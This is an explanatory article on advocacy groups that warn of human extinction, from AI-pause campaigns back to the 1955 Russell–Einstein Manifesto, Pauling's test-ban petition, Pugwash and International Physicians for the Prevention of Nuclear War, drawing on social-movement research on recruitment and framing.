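# Advocacy organisations that warn of human extinction, and how they reach scientists and the public

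## What extinction-awareness groups are

Extinction-awareness groups campaign to make people and governments act on the danger of human extinction. The oldest groups grew out of scientists' alarm at nuclear weapons in the 1950s. Most of the newest groups campaign on artificial intelligence (AI), especially superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. They range from groups with a few paid staff and a website to ones that can bring thousands of people out to protest.

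Extinction risk is the chance that an event or technology kills every human. Existential risk, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002, also includes any permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that can never be overthrown or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Campaigners often use the two terms interchangeably, and the best-known estimates are of existential risk. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024), a study of lawyers who work on these dangers, gives Ord's breakdown as one in ten for AI, one in thirty for engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each for nuclear war and climate change. Ord concedes that such figures are highly speculative, and William MacAskill, a philosopher from the same circle, has suggested a total that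 is probably below one percent. If Ord is even roughly right, the anti-nuclear and climate movements have warned of extinction from dangers that are quite unlikely to cause it, though either could kill enormous numbers of people.

A single-cause group campaigns on only one danger or demand. Such groups are common well outside this field. Jubilee 2000, for instance, asked only for the cancellation of poor countries' debts. Tilly (2004), in *Social Movements, 1768-2004*, quotes one of its organisers, who said that after four years there were campaigns in 68 countries, each autonomous but with the same goals and symbols.

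Extinction-awareness groups differ from research centres, although people often move between the two. A centre such as Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk studies the danger and publishes its findings, while a campaign group already thinks the danger serious enough to act on and works mainly to persuade others. The two kinds of organisation overlap. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that funds research, also released *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which swarms of small drones kill people in great numbers. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement is unrelated to these groups despite its name. Its followers want people to stop having children, so that humanity dies out by choice and leaves the Earth to other species.

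### What the groups do

Extinction-awareness groups work in five main ways. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch foundation, tries to raise public awareness, mainly through the press. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, collected expert signatures in 2023 for a one-sentence statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. PauseAI recruits members and has chapters, which are national or local branches with their own organisers. ControlAI, based in London, briefs lawmakers. Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, holds disruptive protests, most famously by blocking roads and bridges.

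Each activity rests on a theory of change, a group's account of how its activities should lead to its goal. An expert statement (a short public text that carries weight because of who signs it) gives journalists and ministers a reason to take seriously a claim they might otherwise dismiss as science fiction. A group that briefs lawmakers bets that a few hundred well-informed legislators can move policy before the wider public has made up its mind. Disruptive groups bet that politicians will act only once inaction has become more trouble than action. AI groups usually demand a pause, a halt to the development of the most capable systems, in most proposals under an international treaty, but groups that agree on this demand can disagree completely about how to win it.

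Awareness is the hardest of these aims to define. In the strict sense it means that people name a danger unprompted, but much of the polling measures something else. Bliss cites a 2023 YouGov survey in which 46 percent of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that AI might end the human race, but the survey question had raised that possibility. The word "supporter" needs the same care, because it can mean a paying member, someone who signed a petition or someone who once sent a politician a ready-made email.

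### Why the cause is hard to organise

Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, carried out the first empirical study of the legal side of this movement. The research took three years and included 53 interviews, mostly with lawyers and policy advocates, and five months inside the Legal Priorities Project, a small organisation founded in 2020 by students and a visiting professor at Harvard Law School. Bliss sat in on 59 of its online meetings, continued attending afterwards and began to take part in its strategy discussions. Bliss discloses this involvement in the article, along with sympathy for the cause. The interviewees also advised governments and wrote legal research, and few had ever tried to organise a mass protest. Despite these limits, their account of the obstacles is detailed and often unflattering to themselves.

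The most basic obstacle for these groups is that the harm they warn of has never happened, and people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example. People also respond weakly to very large numbers of victims and strongly to a single named victim. One of Bliss's interviewees said that cutting the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 10 percent would be a major win, but campaigners could not observe that drop when it happened or show who caused it.

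In the movements that scholars have studied most, the people who have been wronged organise and complain themselves. The great majority of those who stand to lose from extinction are future generations, who cannot do this because, as another interviewee put it, there is "no time travel". This affects advocates' morale. One who had worked in animal welfare remembered meetings at which colleagues cried together, and found nothing like it here. Others spoke of a "missing mood", a gap between what they believed was at stake and what they managed to feel about it, and one of them remarked that you cannot make a graphic documentary about people who don't exist yet.

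An extinction in the next few decades would kill everyone now alive, and living people can march, vote and write letters, as several interviewees pointed out. This suggests that a group will recruit more easily the nearer it believes the danger to be, since it can talk to people about their own lives and their children's. But the argument depends on how good the forecast is, and a group that names a date risks its reputation.

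Politicians have more immediate worries, which one advocate had heard them call "crocodiles closer to the boat". Interviewees described officials who work to a 24-hour cycle and regard next year as the long term. One guessed that 99.5 percent of policymakers do not seriously think humans could go extinct within a century, though the fieldwork began before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the dangers of AI a common political topic. Some diplomats from poorer countries also saw the whole subject as a distraction from problems their people already have, and distrusted the rich countries where the theory began.

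Even a government that is persuaded of the risk has a reason to let others pay for prevention, because safety from extinction benefits every country and every later generation, whoever pays for it. And a catastrophe that starts in one country can end humanity in all of them. Many of these groups therefore ask for treaties, since changing one country's policy isn't enough to prevent extinction.

### Ideas from research on social movements

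Sociologists have spent decades asking why some causes attract followers and others, no less deserving, do not. Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson (1980), in *Social Networks and Social Movements*, used existing research and two sets of their own data to show that joining depends heavily on being close to existing members, having the time, and having formed a bond with someone in the group. Older work had explained joining by personality and belief, which they showed was at best a partial explanation.

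The clearest illustration is Freedom Summer, the 1964 project that took volunteers to Mississippi to work for Black civil rights. The sociologist Doug McAdam compared the applications of 720 people who went with those of 241 who applied but stayed at home. Because all of them had wanted to go, the comparison is unusually clean. In his 1988 book on the project, quoted in Milan's *Activism and social linkages*, McAdam wrote that the volunteers were "not appreciably more committed" than the no-shows. They had closer ties to the project and to one another. Walgrave and Wouters wrote in *The Missing Link in the Diffusion of Protest* (2014) that the role of such ties in recruitment had become close to orthodoxy, though they added that mass media and organised effort recruit people too.

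Extinction groups have a ready-made network in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many of the people Bliss met had come through it. But people recruited through friends tend to resemble those friends. In a 2020 survey of effective altruists, about 70 percent of respondents were male and 76 percent white, with a median age of 27. A group that grows only through those ties will quickly find engineers and philosophy graduates but may never reach trade unionists.

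Tilly, a historical sociologist, argued that movements display four qualities to the public: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Sober clothes and the presence of clergy or dignitaries show worthiness, matching badges show unity, signatures and full streets show numbers, and marching in bad weather shows commitment. An extinction-awareness group's list of Nobel laureates mainly shows worthiness and does little to show numbers. Tilly also distinguished a campaign, which is a sustained effort, from a single petition or declaration. By that standard, an expert statement is at most one part of a campaign, since people may not follow it up.

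Researchers have since tested how bystanders respond to the four qualities. *How Tilly's WUNC Works* (WUNC is formed from the qualities' initials) reports three online experiments in which people who rated a movement higher on the four qualities also tended to think it more legitimate and more effective. Movements that combined a focus on a single issue with a visibly mixed membership got the best results. People said they were more willing to join those movements, though saying so takes much less effort than joining. Most extinction groups have a single issue, but the way they recruit makes a mixed membership difficult to achieve. *We Won't Be Divided, We Stand United!* (2024), an analysis of 2,849 social media messages from movement organisations, adds diversity to Tilly's list as a fifth quality.

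Scholars use "framing" to mean the way a group presents its cause so that events make sense and action seems called for. A full frame includes a diagnosis of what is wrong, a remedy, and a reason for the listener to act. An AI group might say that companies are racing to build superintelligence, that a treaty could stop them, and that the listener's own family is in danger. Polletta and Chen (2011) conclude from earlier studies that clear, focused and coherent frames persuade more people to join, which is one advantage of having a single cause. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, treat framing as one factor, alongside the resources a movement can muster and the political openings it meets.

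The people in Bliss's study were deliberately bad at framing. They prized doubt and distrusted strong emotion. "Anyone who comes across as overly certain will be greeted with suspicion," one said. They cared so little about group identity that they had no name for themselves, so Bliss coined the term "existential advocates". Bliss thinks these habits are almost exactly the opposite of what builds a mass movement, but also that they helped the advocates stay focused on a danger that most people easily forget. A group that states its fears with all the proper caveats will struggle to rouse the public, but dropping them may lose it the scientists whose endorsements it needs. Some people still tried to rouse the public, and a small protest movement began holding demonstrations about AI in the spring of 2023.

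Protest can also have a radical flank effect, in which a movement's disruptive groups change support for its moderate ones. A group that asks for a meeting and a modest bill may look reasonable next to people who glue themselves to a road, and a minister may prefer to deal with it. Or the public may fail to tell the two apart, and the moderates may lose support over a blockade they had no part in. Each case needs its own evidence, and disruptive groups have an obvious interest in believing that they help the moderates.

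### Four questions to ask of any group

Who joined the group, how did it win over scientists, how was it funded, and what resulted? The first two questions come from research on personal ties and on worthiness. A group may recruit scientists through a friend's letter, a shared profession or a statement mild enough for nearly anyone to sign, and the method affects how much a signature is worth.

This field has relied on a few very rich donors. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had pledged much of a fortune once valued at 29 billion dollars to reducing existential risk. Funding fell steeply after FTX collapsed in late 2022, and a court later convicted him of fraud. Small membership payments bring in far less money, but that income is less likely to disappear suddenly.

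The hardest question is whether these groups have made a difference. They publish counts of things such as signatures, meetings and press articles, which don't show whether the law or the danger itself has changed. Where a law or treaty was adopted, other people usually wanted it too. The advocates whom Bliss observed asked of each plan what would have happened without it. That is a fair but severe test of the groups themselves, since a large, admired and well-funded campaign can still have made no difference.

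## Scientists' appeals against nuclear war, 1955 to 1963

In July 1955 two groups of eminent scientists warned that nuclear war could destroy humanity. The philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July, and eighteen Nobel laureates issued the Mainau Declaration from an island in Lake Constance on 15 July. In 1957 the American chemist Linus Pauling began a petition against nuclear tests, and some of Russell's collaborators held the first Pugwash conference, a private meeting of scientists from both sides of the Cold War. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Few groups in this field can point to a treaty as these scientists could, though how much they contributed to it is still disputed.

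### How Russell chose the signatories

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, and fallout fell on a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men aboard. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist in London who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb, deduced from the radioactive dust that this type of bomb produced far more fallout than American officials had admitted. In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) recalls telling Bertrand Russell, who grew increasingly agitated and described his fears in a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", on 23 December.

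Russell received many letters after the broadcast. One came from Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French Communist and Nobel laureate who presided over the pro-Soviet World Peace Council. He wanted an international conference of scientists to write a statement on nuclear war. Russell preferred a declaration by a few famous people, and replied that it was "very important that the signatories should have no common political complexion".

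Bone's *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* explains why this mattered so much to Russell. In 1950 the World Peace Council had launched the Stockholm Appeal, a petition for an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons. The demand suited Moscow, which had the larger army and fewer bombs, and many people in the West came to regard any talk of peace as Soviet propaganda. Russell doubted that a statement from Westerners would carry any weight in Russia, but he also didn't want the project to look like a Communist move. He was partly protected from that suspicion because he had been attacking Soviet rule in print since 1920.

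Russell approached Albert Einstein first, in February 1955. Einstein was enthusiastic but ill, and suggested that "politically tinged" people such as Joliot-Curie could sign if others offset them. In early April Russell sent a draft to Einstein and seventeen other scientists. He was flying from Rome to Paris on 18 April when the pilot announced that Einstein had died. Russell assumed the plan was over, but a letter with Einstein's signature was waiting at his hotel.

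At most eight of the other seventeen signed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr did not answer repeated letters and telegrams for weeks, then sent a short note saying that he wanted nothing to do with the plan. Soviet academicians praised it but declined to sign. Russell never heard from the Chinese scientist on his list, and thought he had probably got the address wrong. Harold Urey, an American laureate, told Russell that he could accept Communists from Communist countries but disliked those from democracies. The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn objected that the Eastern side had misused peace resolutions for propaganda. Lord Adrian, the president of the Royal Society, agreed with the principles but confirmed, when Russell asked, that he was reluctant because the text was too eloquent.

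Pauling had heard of the plan second-hand and volunteered, which brought the number of signatories, including Russell, to eleven. Nine already held Nobel Prizes: Einstein, Max Born, Percy Bridgman, Cecil Powell and Hideki Yukawa in physics, Joliot-Curie and Pauling in chemistry, Hermann Muller in medicine and Russell in literature. Rotblat became the tenth laureate in 1995, when he won the Peace Prize. The eleventh signatory, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, never won a Nobel Prize. He was the only signatory from a Communist country, and none was a Soviet citizen, so the list fell well short of the balance Russell had wanted.

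### War or the end of the species

In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) the signatories speak as "members of the species Man, whose continued existence is in doubt". They call the destruction of London, New York and Moscow one of the minor disasters of a hydrogen-bomb war, because the world might recover from it in a few centuries. They are more worried about fallout, and report that the best authorities agree such a war "might quite possibly put an end to the human race", though none of them would call the worst outcome certain. They then tell readers that people must either give up war or accept the end of their species.

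The Russell-Einstein Manifesto rejects the compromise of banning the bomb but keeping war, because both sides would start making hydrogen bombs again as soon as fighting broke out. It also acknowledges that readers might resist this conclusion because "mankind" feels vague and people scarcely realise that the danger is to themselves and their children. Bliss's interviewees were still struggling with this problem almost seventy years later.

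The argument is weakest on deterrence, the idea that fear of these weapons keeps the peace. The signatories barely discuss it, yet Russell took it seriously. In an unpublished note that December, which Bone quotes, he wrote that the world owed its peace to both sides having nuclear weapons. The manifesto's formal demand was also far milder than its rhetoric. The signatories asked governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes and to settle their disputes peacefully. Governments could do both without giving up any nuclear weapons.

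Russell had to compromise to hold the coalition together. He thought little of proposals to ban nuclear weapons, but added a paragraph welcoming such an agreement as a first step because, he told Muller, he felt obliged "to conciliate Communist opinion". Muller signed only with a footnote saying that any reduction of armaments must be balanced. Joliot-Curie was still raising objections the night before the launch, when his envoy arrived from Paris at 11.30 to negotiate. Nobody could change the text without losing Einstein's signature, so Joliot-Curie got footnotes as well. One specified that mankind should renounce war "as a means of settling differences between States", which does not rule out revolutions.

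The *Observer*, a British Sunday newspaper, arranged and paid for the launch on condition that its role stayed secret for the time being. Russell muttered all week beforehand that it would be "a damp squib", but journalists filled the largest room in London's Caxton Hall, the evening papers ran banner headlines, and hundreds of letters and cables arrived from many countries. Russell mainly remembered the day for mistakenly leaving Born off the list of signatories and even saying that Born had refused to sign.

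### The laureates' own declaration

Born was also working on a rival text. He and Otto Hahn, the German chemist who had discovered nuclear fission, organised the Mainau Declaration at the annual gathering of laureates in Lindau. Its first eighteen signatories were all science laureates who leaned towards the West. Hahn refused to sign Russell's text because he thought the number of Communists and Easterners among its signatories would damage his own project. Born told Russell that he had taken the idea of a purely Western appeal from Infeld, the only person from the Eastern bloc who signed Russell's text. Born, Muller and Yukawa signed both documents.

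*This Day in History*, a calendar of environmental events, quotes the Mainau laureates as conceding that fear of nuclear weapons was perhaps preserving peace. But they thought it a delusion for governments to rely on that fear for long, since "fear and tension have often engendered wars". They urged all states to give up force as a last resort of policy. They made a better case on deterrence than the manifesto did, because they answered the argument officials used.

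The organisers invited every other laureate to sign, and within a year the number of signatories reached 52, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *An unrelenting opposition to Earth's most dangerous weapons*. Russell signed in January 1956 but complained that nobody from behind the Iron Curtain had. The Mainau Declaration had far more laureate signatories than the manifesto, but it produced no organisation. The manifesto opened with a call for scientists to meet in conference, which gave its signatories a next step. Laureates revived the Mainau format decades later.

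### Pauling's petition

Pauling's appeal was much more modest than either declaration. He drafted the short text with the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon in May 1957, after giving a speech in St Louis. It called for an immediate international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. They argued that each test spread more radioactive material over the whole world, damaging people's health and causing more children to be born with serious defects. They presented a test ban as a first step towards disarmament, one that was still feasible while only three countries had the bomb.

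Pauling and his wife, the peace campaigner Ava Helen Pauling, ran the campaign largely by post from California. They mailed copies of the appeal to scientists they knew or could find an address for, and asked them to sign it, show it to colleagues and send the sheets back. About 2,000 Americans signed within weeks. The Paulings then wrote to scientists abroad, and in January 1958 they presented 9,235 signatures to the United Nations. Later signatures brought the total to 11,021 from 49 countries, including those of about three dozen Nobel laureates. Pauling said the campaign cost a few hundred dollars.

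Russell's eleven signatories showed what Tilly called worthiness, and Pauling added numbers. But signatures collected by post showed less than famous names did, since most of Pauling's signatories had no special knowledge of radiation, and those in Communist countries may have signed because their governments approved. The physicist Edward Teller, the best-known advocate of the hydrogen bomb, debated Pauling on television in February 1958 and argued that the danger from fallout was tiny and that the United States needed to keep testing. The two disagreed partly because nobody had measured the effects of very small doses of radiation. Any harm would be a slight increase in cancers and birth defects, spread across billions of people.

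### How a statement became an organisation

Within days of the manifesto's launch, Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist in Ohio, offered to pay anonymously for the conference it called for. He proposed holding it at his house in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Russell and his colleagues preferred New Delhi, where the Indian government had offered to host, but gave up that plan in late 1956, when the Suez crisis and the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising damaged international relations. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis had also offered to help if they met in Monte Carlo. The scientists accepted Eaton's offer and met at Pugwash in July 1957.

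McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* lists 22 participants from ten countries, including seven Americans, three Soviets and one scientist each from China and Poland. Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist who had been Russell's link to Joliot-Curie, did much of the preparation and attended, but Russell kept him off the official list so that the meeting would look more neutral. Rotblat thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but the participants broadly agreed. He attributed this largely to their scientific training, and to about 70 percent of them being physicists who knew each other personally or from their research papers.

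They decided to continue, and appointed a committee of five with Russell in the chair. Rotblat and the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch then sent some British and American scientists a questionnaire about what Pugwash should do. It offered three options: large meetings that would issue resolutions to the world, smaller ones at which scientists would clarify their own thinking, and still smaller ones aimed at influencing governments. Few respondents wanted the large public meetings. The committee met in London that December, argued for two days and chose the two smaller formats, with public events as rare exceptions. Nearly 10,000 people came to one of these events, in Vienna in 1958, to hear Russell and nine other speakers.

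Pugwash kept its meetings private so that participants could speak freely. They came by invitation, represented only themselves and met without reporters. A Soviet physicist could consider an American proposal without seeming to commit Moscow to it, and an American could consider a Soviet proposal without the newspapers reporting it the next day. Privacy suited Pugwash because it hoped to influence governments through advisers they already trusted. Pauling needed to persuade voters, whom he could reach only in public. He also wanted the widest possible alliance against the bomb, including Communists, whereas Pugwash had to be careful about whom it was associated with.

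In 1960 the Soviet government invited Pugwash to a disarmament congress in Moscow, and the senior Soviet member, Alexander Topchiev, formally proposed that Pugwash accept. Rotblat opposed the idea as an obvious propaganda exercise and won. Rotblat writes that Topchiev took him aside afterwards and thanked him warmly for defeating the proposal.

Eaton, who fully financed the first three Pugwash conferences, was a harder problem. The scientists wanted a quiet donor, but he compared the FBI to the Gestapo on television, described himself as the founder of Pugwash and accepted the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. The Ford Foundation had meanwhile refused a grant, partly because it found Pugwash too political. The committee looked for money elsewhere, and in September 1960 its American members announced in the press that Eaton would attend future conferences only as a guest.

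The organisation survived the break. Kraft and Sachse (2020) report in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that about 430 scientists had attended at least one conference by 1967. Later conferences drew people close to Western governments, such as Henry Kissinger and Britain's Solly Zuckerman.

### What it cost to sign

Some people stayed away because they feared the consequences. Russell struggled to find a chairman for the launch and suspected that those who refused were timid. Rotblat agreed at once. Muller later declined to help organise the conference in America, partly because he thought the public would suspect any scientist who met Communist delegates. According to Rotblat, critics called Westerners who took part Communists or fellow travellers, or dupes when that charge was too absurd to be believed.

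Pauling faced more serious consequences than most. In June 1960 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee, which investigated alleged Communist influence, called him to Washington to explain how he gathered so many signatures. The signatures were public, but Senator Thomas Dodd wanted the names of the people who had helped collect them. Pauling refused, saying they might suffer for it. He refused again in October, though he risked prison for contempt of Congress. The subcommittee never cited him for contempt, but it published a report accusing him of lending his name to Communist peace campaigns. Pauling had already given up his post as head of chemistry at the California Institute of Technology in 1958, after pressure over his politics. He left the institute altogether in 1963, soon after the announcement of his Nobel Peace Prize, which *Life* magazine called an insult from Norway.

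In May 1961 the same subcommittee published a critical study of the Pugwash conferences, aimed mainly at Eaton and Russell. It criticised the participants less harshly because by then they included senior advisers to President Kennedy.

### What led to the test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 and began negotiating a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the Americans followed. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. On 5 August 1963, the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground.

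Some accounts give Pugwash a large share of the credit. McMaster University says it played "a crucial role", and Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, call its background work vital. Kraft and Sachse are more cautious. The leaders of Pugwash preferred to talk in person or by telephone and were wary of writing down anything sensitive. These habits made Pugwash useful but left much of its work undocumented. Even with better records, it would be hard to say whether an informal remark that an official later repeated to a minister should count as influence.

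One Pugwash idea did reach the negotiations. The Americans wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to check for secret underground tests, and the Soviets saw inspectors as spies. At the London conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic earthquake recorders instead, and Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. But the two sides never agreed on how many inspections should accompany the recorders. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the problem Pugwash had helped with most, so the recorders were not needed.

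In 1961 Pauling sent telegrams to both Kennedy and Khrushchev urging them not to resume testing, and he later sent Khrushchev a draft treaty, according to Nobel Prize Outreach. This does not show that he changed either leader's mind. On 10 October 1963, the day the test ban treaty came into force, the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced that Pauling had won the Peace Prize held over from 1962. At the ceremony its chairman, Gunnar Jahn, asked whether anyone believed the treaty would have come so soon if no scientist had kept warning governments and the public of the danger. The question was fair, but Jahn was defending his committee's choice of Pauling.

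Research on fallout probably had more effect than any signed appeal. From 1958 a citizens' group in St Louis, which Commoner had helped to found, collected children's milk teeth and tested them for strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions that the body stores in bone much as it does calcium. Its first results, published in *Science* in 1961, showed the amount rising among children born in the early 1950s. Parents who might have ignored a warning about human extinction could worry about their own child's teeth. When Kennedy presented the test ban treaty on television in July 1963, he spoke of children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones.

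The historian Lawrence Wittner, author of a three-volume history of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives public protest much more credit. He thinks that before 1954 peace groups had at most a "braking action" on the arms race. In *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) he argues that popular pressure from the late 1950s onwards pushed governments first to pause testing and then to agree to the treaty. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, founded in 1958, brought tens of thousands of people to its Easter marches, and in November 1961 Women Strike for Peace organised protests in dozens of American cities on a single day. But the timing doesn't fit his argument perfectly, since the pause collapsed in 1961, when the British movement was close to its peak.

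The Cuban crisis explains the timing better. It frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev and gave them a reason to reach an agreement quickly. They also hoped that a ban would make it harder for other countries, especially China, to build a bomb. But the crisis doesn't explain why they chose a test ban. Diplomats had been discussing one for years because scientists and protesters had made testing a public issue. Diplomacy and protest also overlapped. Norman Cousins, who had helped to found SANE, the main American group against testing, carried messages between the two leaders from October 1962 to August 1963.

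The terms of the treaty suggest that the argument about fallout had worked. The treaty dealt with nearly everything people feared about fallout but did very little to prevent the war that Russell and the Mainau laureates had warned of. After 1963 the United States exploded more nuclear devices than it had before, almost all of them underground. Once the fallout stopped, many people lost interest in the bomb, and by the 1980s the world had about 70,000 nuclear weapons.

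## Physicians against nuclear war and the campaign for a ban treaty

In December 1980 three American and three Soviet doctors met in Geneva and founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW). Like Pugwash, IPPNW brought together people from both sides of the Cold War, but the doctors wanted publicity. By 1985 it had 135,000 members in 40 countries and a Nobel Peace Prize. In 2007 it launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), and 122 governments voted in 2017 for the treaty ICAN wanted, which prohibits nuclear weapons outright. No nuclear-armed country has joined the treaty.

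### The Boston study

Bernard Lown, a Harvard cardiologist, had recently developed a new kind of defibrillator when a colleague talked him into attending a 1961 lecture on the arms race by Philip Noel-Baker, a British politician and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Lown (2008) admits in *Prescription for Survival* that he expected to waste an evening. He came away thinking that nuclear war threatened far more people than the sudden cardiac deaths he was trying to prevent. He gathered about a dozen doctors at his house every two weeks, and they founded Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) and worked out what a nuclear attack would do to Boston.

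The doctors assumed that ten weapons totalling 56 megatons would hit Massachusetts. Lown's twelve-year-old daughter counted the hospital beds in the blast, fire and radiation zones, and had nightmares for years. Of the 2.9 million people in greater Boston, a million would die at once, another million would be fatally injured, and half a million more would be hurt but probably survive. Only a tenth of the city's 6,500 doctors would be fit to work. The group calculated that each would have about 1,700 injured people to treat. Working twenty hours a day and spending ten minutes on each patient, a doctor would need up to two weeks to see them all once, without X-rays, blood or drugs.

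Bernard Lown and his colleagues concluded that medicine had nothing to offer after a nuclear attack, so doctors had to prevent nuclear war as they would an incurable disease. Joseph Garland, the editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, first rejected their articles as political, but changed his mind after reading them over a weekend. Lown expected the Pentagon to attack the findings after their publication in May 1962, but military staff instead asked for nearly 600 reprints.

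This claim was smaller than Russell's about the end of the species, and much harder to dismiss, because doctors could defend it with their own expertise and readers could picture the hospitals. But it didn't settle the argument about deterrence, since a government could accept every figure in the study and still conclude that it needed nuclear weapons to prevent an attack on Boston.

### Why Lown needed Chazov

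By the late 1970s Lown thought PSR had failed. He told the peace researcher Metta Spencer in a 1994 interview, *Lown, Bernard*, that the group had influenced public opinion but could not slow the arms race. Whenever its members argued for disarmament, people answered, "You can't trust the Russians." Lown decided to show that Americans could work with them.

Lown was already friends with Evgeny Chazov, a Soviet cardiologist he had worked with for years and the personal physician of the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Chazov liked the idea of an international movement but didn't want to lead it, because he expected politicians to take it over and ruin his career. He also feared losing the modern hospital he was building (Wittner, 2009, *Another Nobel Controversy*). Lown changed his mind after a four-hour argument in Moscow in March 1980.

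The partnership nearly collapsed within months. Lown had invited American medical professors to a meeting that June and asked Chazov for a letter of support. Sixty-two leading Soviet academicians signed the reply. Its first and last pages were warm, but on the middle page they accused American imperialists of starting the arms race. Lown writes in his memoir that he and a colleague kept the text from the 32 professors who came, told them that it contained some unfortunate language, and carried on. Lown saw that Chazov had to follow the party line for a movement to exist in the Soviet Union, but that doing so would make one impossible in the United States.

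The six doctors who met in Geneva dealt with this problem by agreeing on four rules, according to the Nobel Foundation's *International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (1986). IPPNW would address only nuclear war. Its members would act from their professional duty to protect life. They would include doctors from East and West and spread the same facts everywhere. IPPNW could recommend steps to prevent war, but it would take no position on any government's specific policies.

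The rule about nuclear war limited IPPNW to a single cause. Lown's circle had already left out Helen Caldicott, PSR's president and a gifted speaker, who was then also campaigning against nuclear power. The rule about government policies protected Chazov, who could hardly criticise his own government in public. It also gave the Americans an answer to anyone who accused them of blaming only Washington.

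### How the doctors recruited

By recruiting within one profession, IPPNW could use existing networks. Doctors in most countries had societies, journals and conferences, and many knew colleagues abroad. IPPNW was a federation of self-governing national affiliates, some with only a handful of members. Any affiliate could copy the Boston study, and several published reports on what nuclear war would do to their own countries. The affiliates met at a world congress every year from 1981. Members called nuclear war "the final epidemic" and asked the superpowers to stop testing nuclear weapons and to renounce striking first.

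Almost two-thirds of IPPNW's 135,000 members were in two countries, with 60,000 in the Soviet Union and 28,000 in the United States, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's profile of the organisation. The Soviet figure is hard to interpret, because joining a group led by Brezhnev's physician was much less risky for a Soviet doctor than protesting without permission, and some may have joined because their superiors expected it.

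Chazov's position gave the doctors access that no other Western peace group had. In June 1982 three American and three Soviet doctors discussed nuclear war for an hour on Soviet television. They told viewers that civil defence could not protect them and talked about the cost of the arms race. Lown put the audience at 100 to 150 million. James Muller, a young Boston cardiologist who spoke Russian, flew to New York with the tape before the broadcast and offered it to the three main American networks, but none would watch it.

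### The dispute over the 1985 prize

The Norwegian Nobel Committee announced IPPNW's prize in October 1985 and invited both presidents to collect it. By then Chazov was a deputy health minister and sat on the Communist Party's Central Committee. In 1973 he had joined other Soviet scientists in denouncing the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov as a tool of enemy propaganda. Sakharov won the Peace Prize in 1975 and had been in internal exile since 1980. West German chancellor Helmut Kohl and nine other Christian Democratic party leaders asked the committee not to give Chazov the prize, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kohl Joins Nobel Protest*. Others accused IPPNW itself of spreading Soviet propaganda, and the *Wall Street Journal* wrote that the committee had "hit a new low".

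The committee's secretary was asked on German television whether any government had made such a request before, and replied that Hitler had in 1935, to stop the prize going to a pacifist in a concentration camp. Kohl's government dropped the matter. The reply was clever but unfair, because Kohl was objecting to the persecution of a dissident.

At a press conference in Oslo on 9 December, reporters asked Chazov about Sakharov, whom critics had accused him of helping to persecute. Chazov said he was there as a representative of doctors against nuclear war and had not expected the question. Then a Soviet television journalist, Lev Novikov, collapsed with a heart attack. Chazov gave him heart massage and Muller gave him mouth-to-mouth resuscitation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Doctors Assist Heart Attack Victim* (1985). Lown, close to tears, told the room that Soviets and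 Americans cooperate in a crisis. Wittner thinks this was the best rebuttal IPPNW could have made, but saving Novikov had no bearing on the accusation against Chazov. The conservative American magazine Chronicles wrote that the interruption had merely rescued "the great Soviet court physician" from further embarrassment.

Lown's better reply to the critics was that contact across the blocs required people like Chazov. A Soviet doctor without political protection risked a labour camp, and one without access to the leadership could change very little. The Nobel Committee took a similar view in its *Press release* (1985), which attached particular importance to Soviet and American doctors having founded IPPNW together.

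This explains why Lown chose Chazov, but it doesn't excuse the letter about Sakharov. Lown told Spencer that the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, approved every public statement Chazov made, whereas American members could say what they liked about Reagan.

Still, the quarrels between IPPNW's two presidents, Lown and Chazov, don't fit the idea that Moscow controlled the organisation. From 1983 Lown wanted the Soviet Union to stop nuclear tests on its own and challenge the Americans to follow. Chazov tried to keep him from proposing this at the 1984 congress, then tried to stop the speech from circulating. A Soviet diplomat, Alexander Bessmertnykh, warned Lown that the Western press would forget a halt after a day's coverage. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, announced a halt that July. The Americans went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1987. Lown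 later conceded that Bessmertnykh was right about the press.

### A million people in New York

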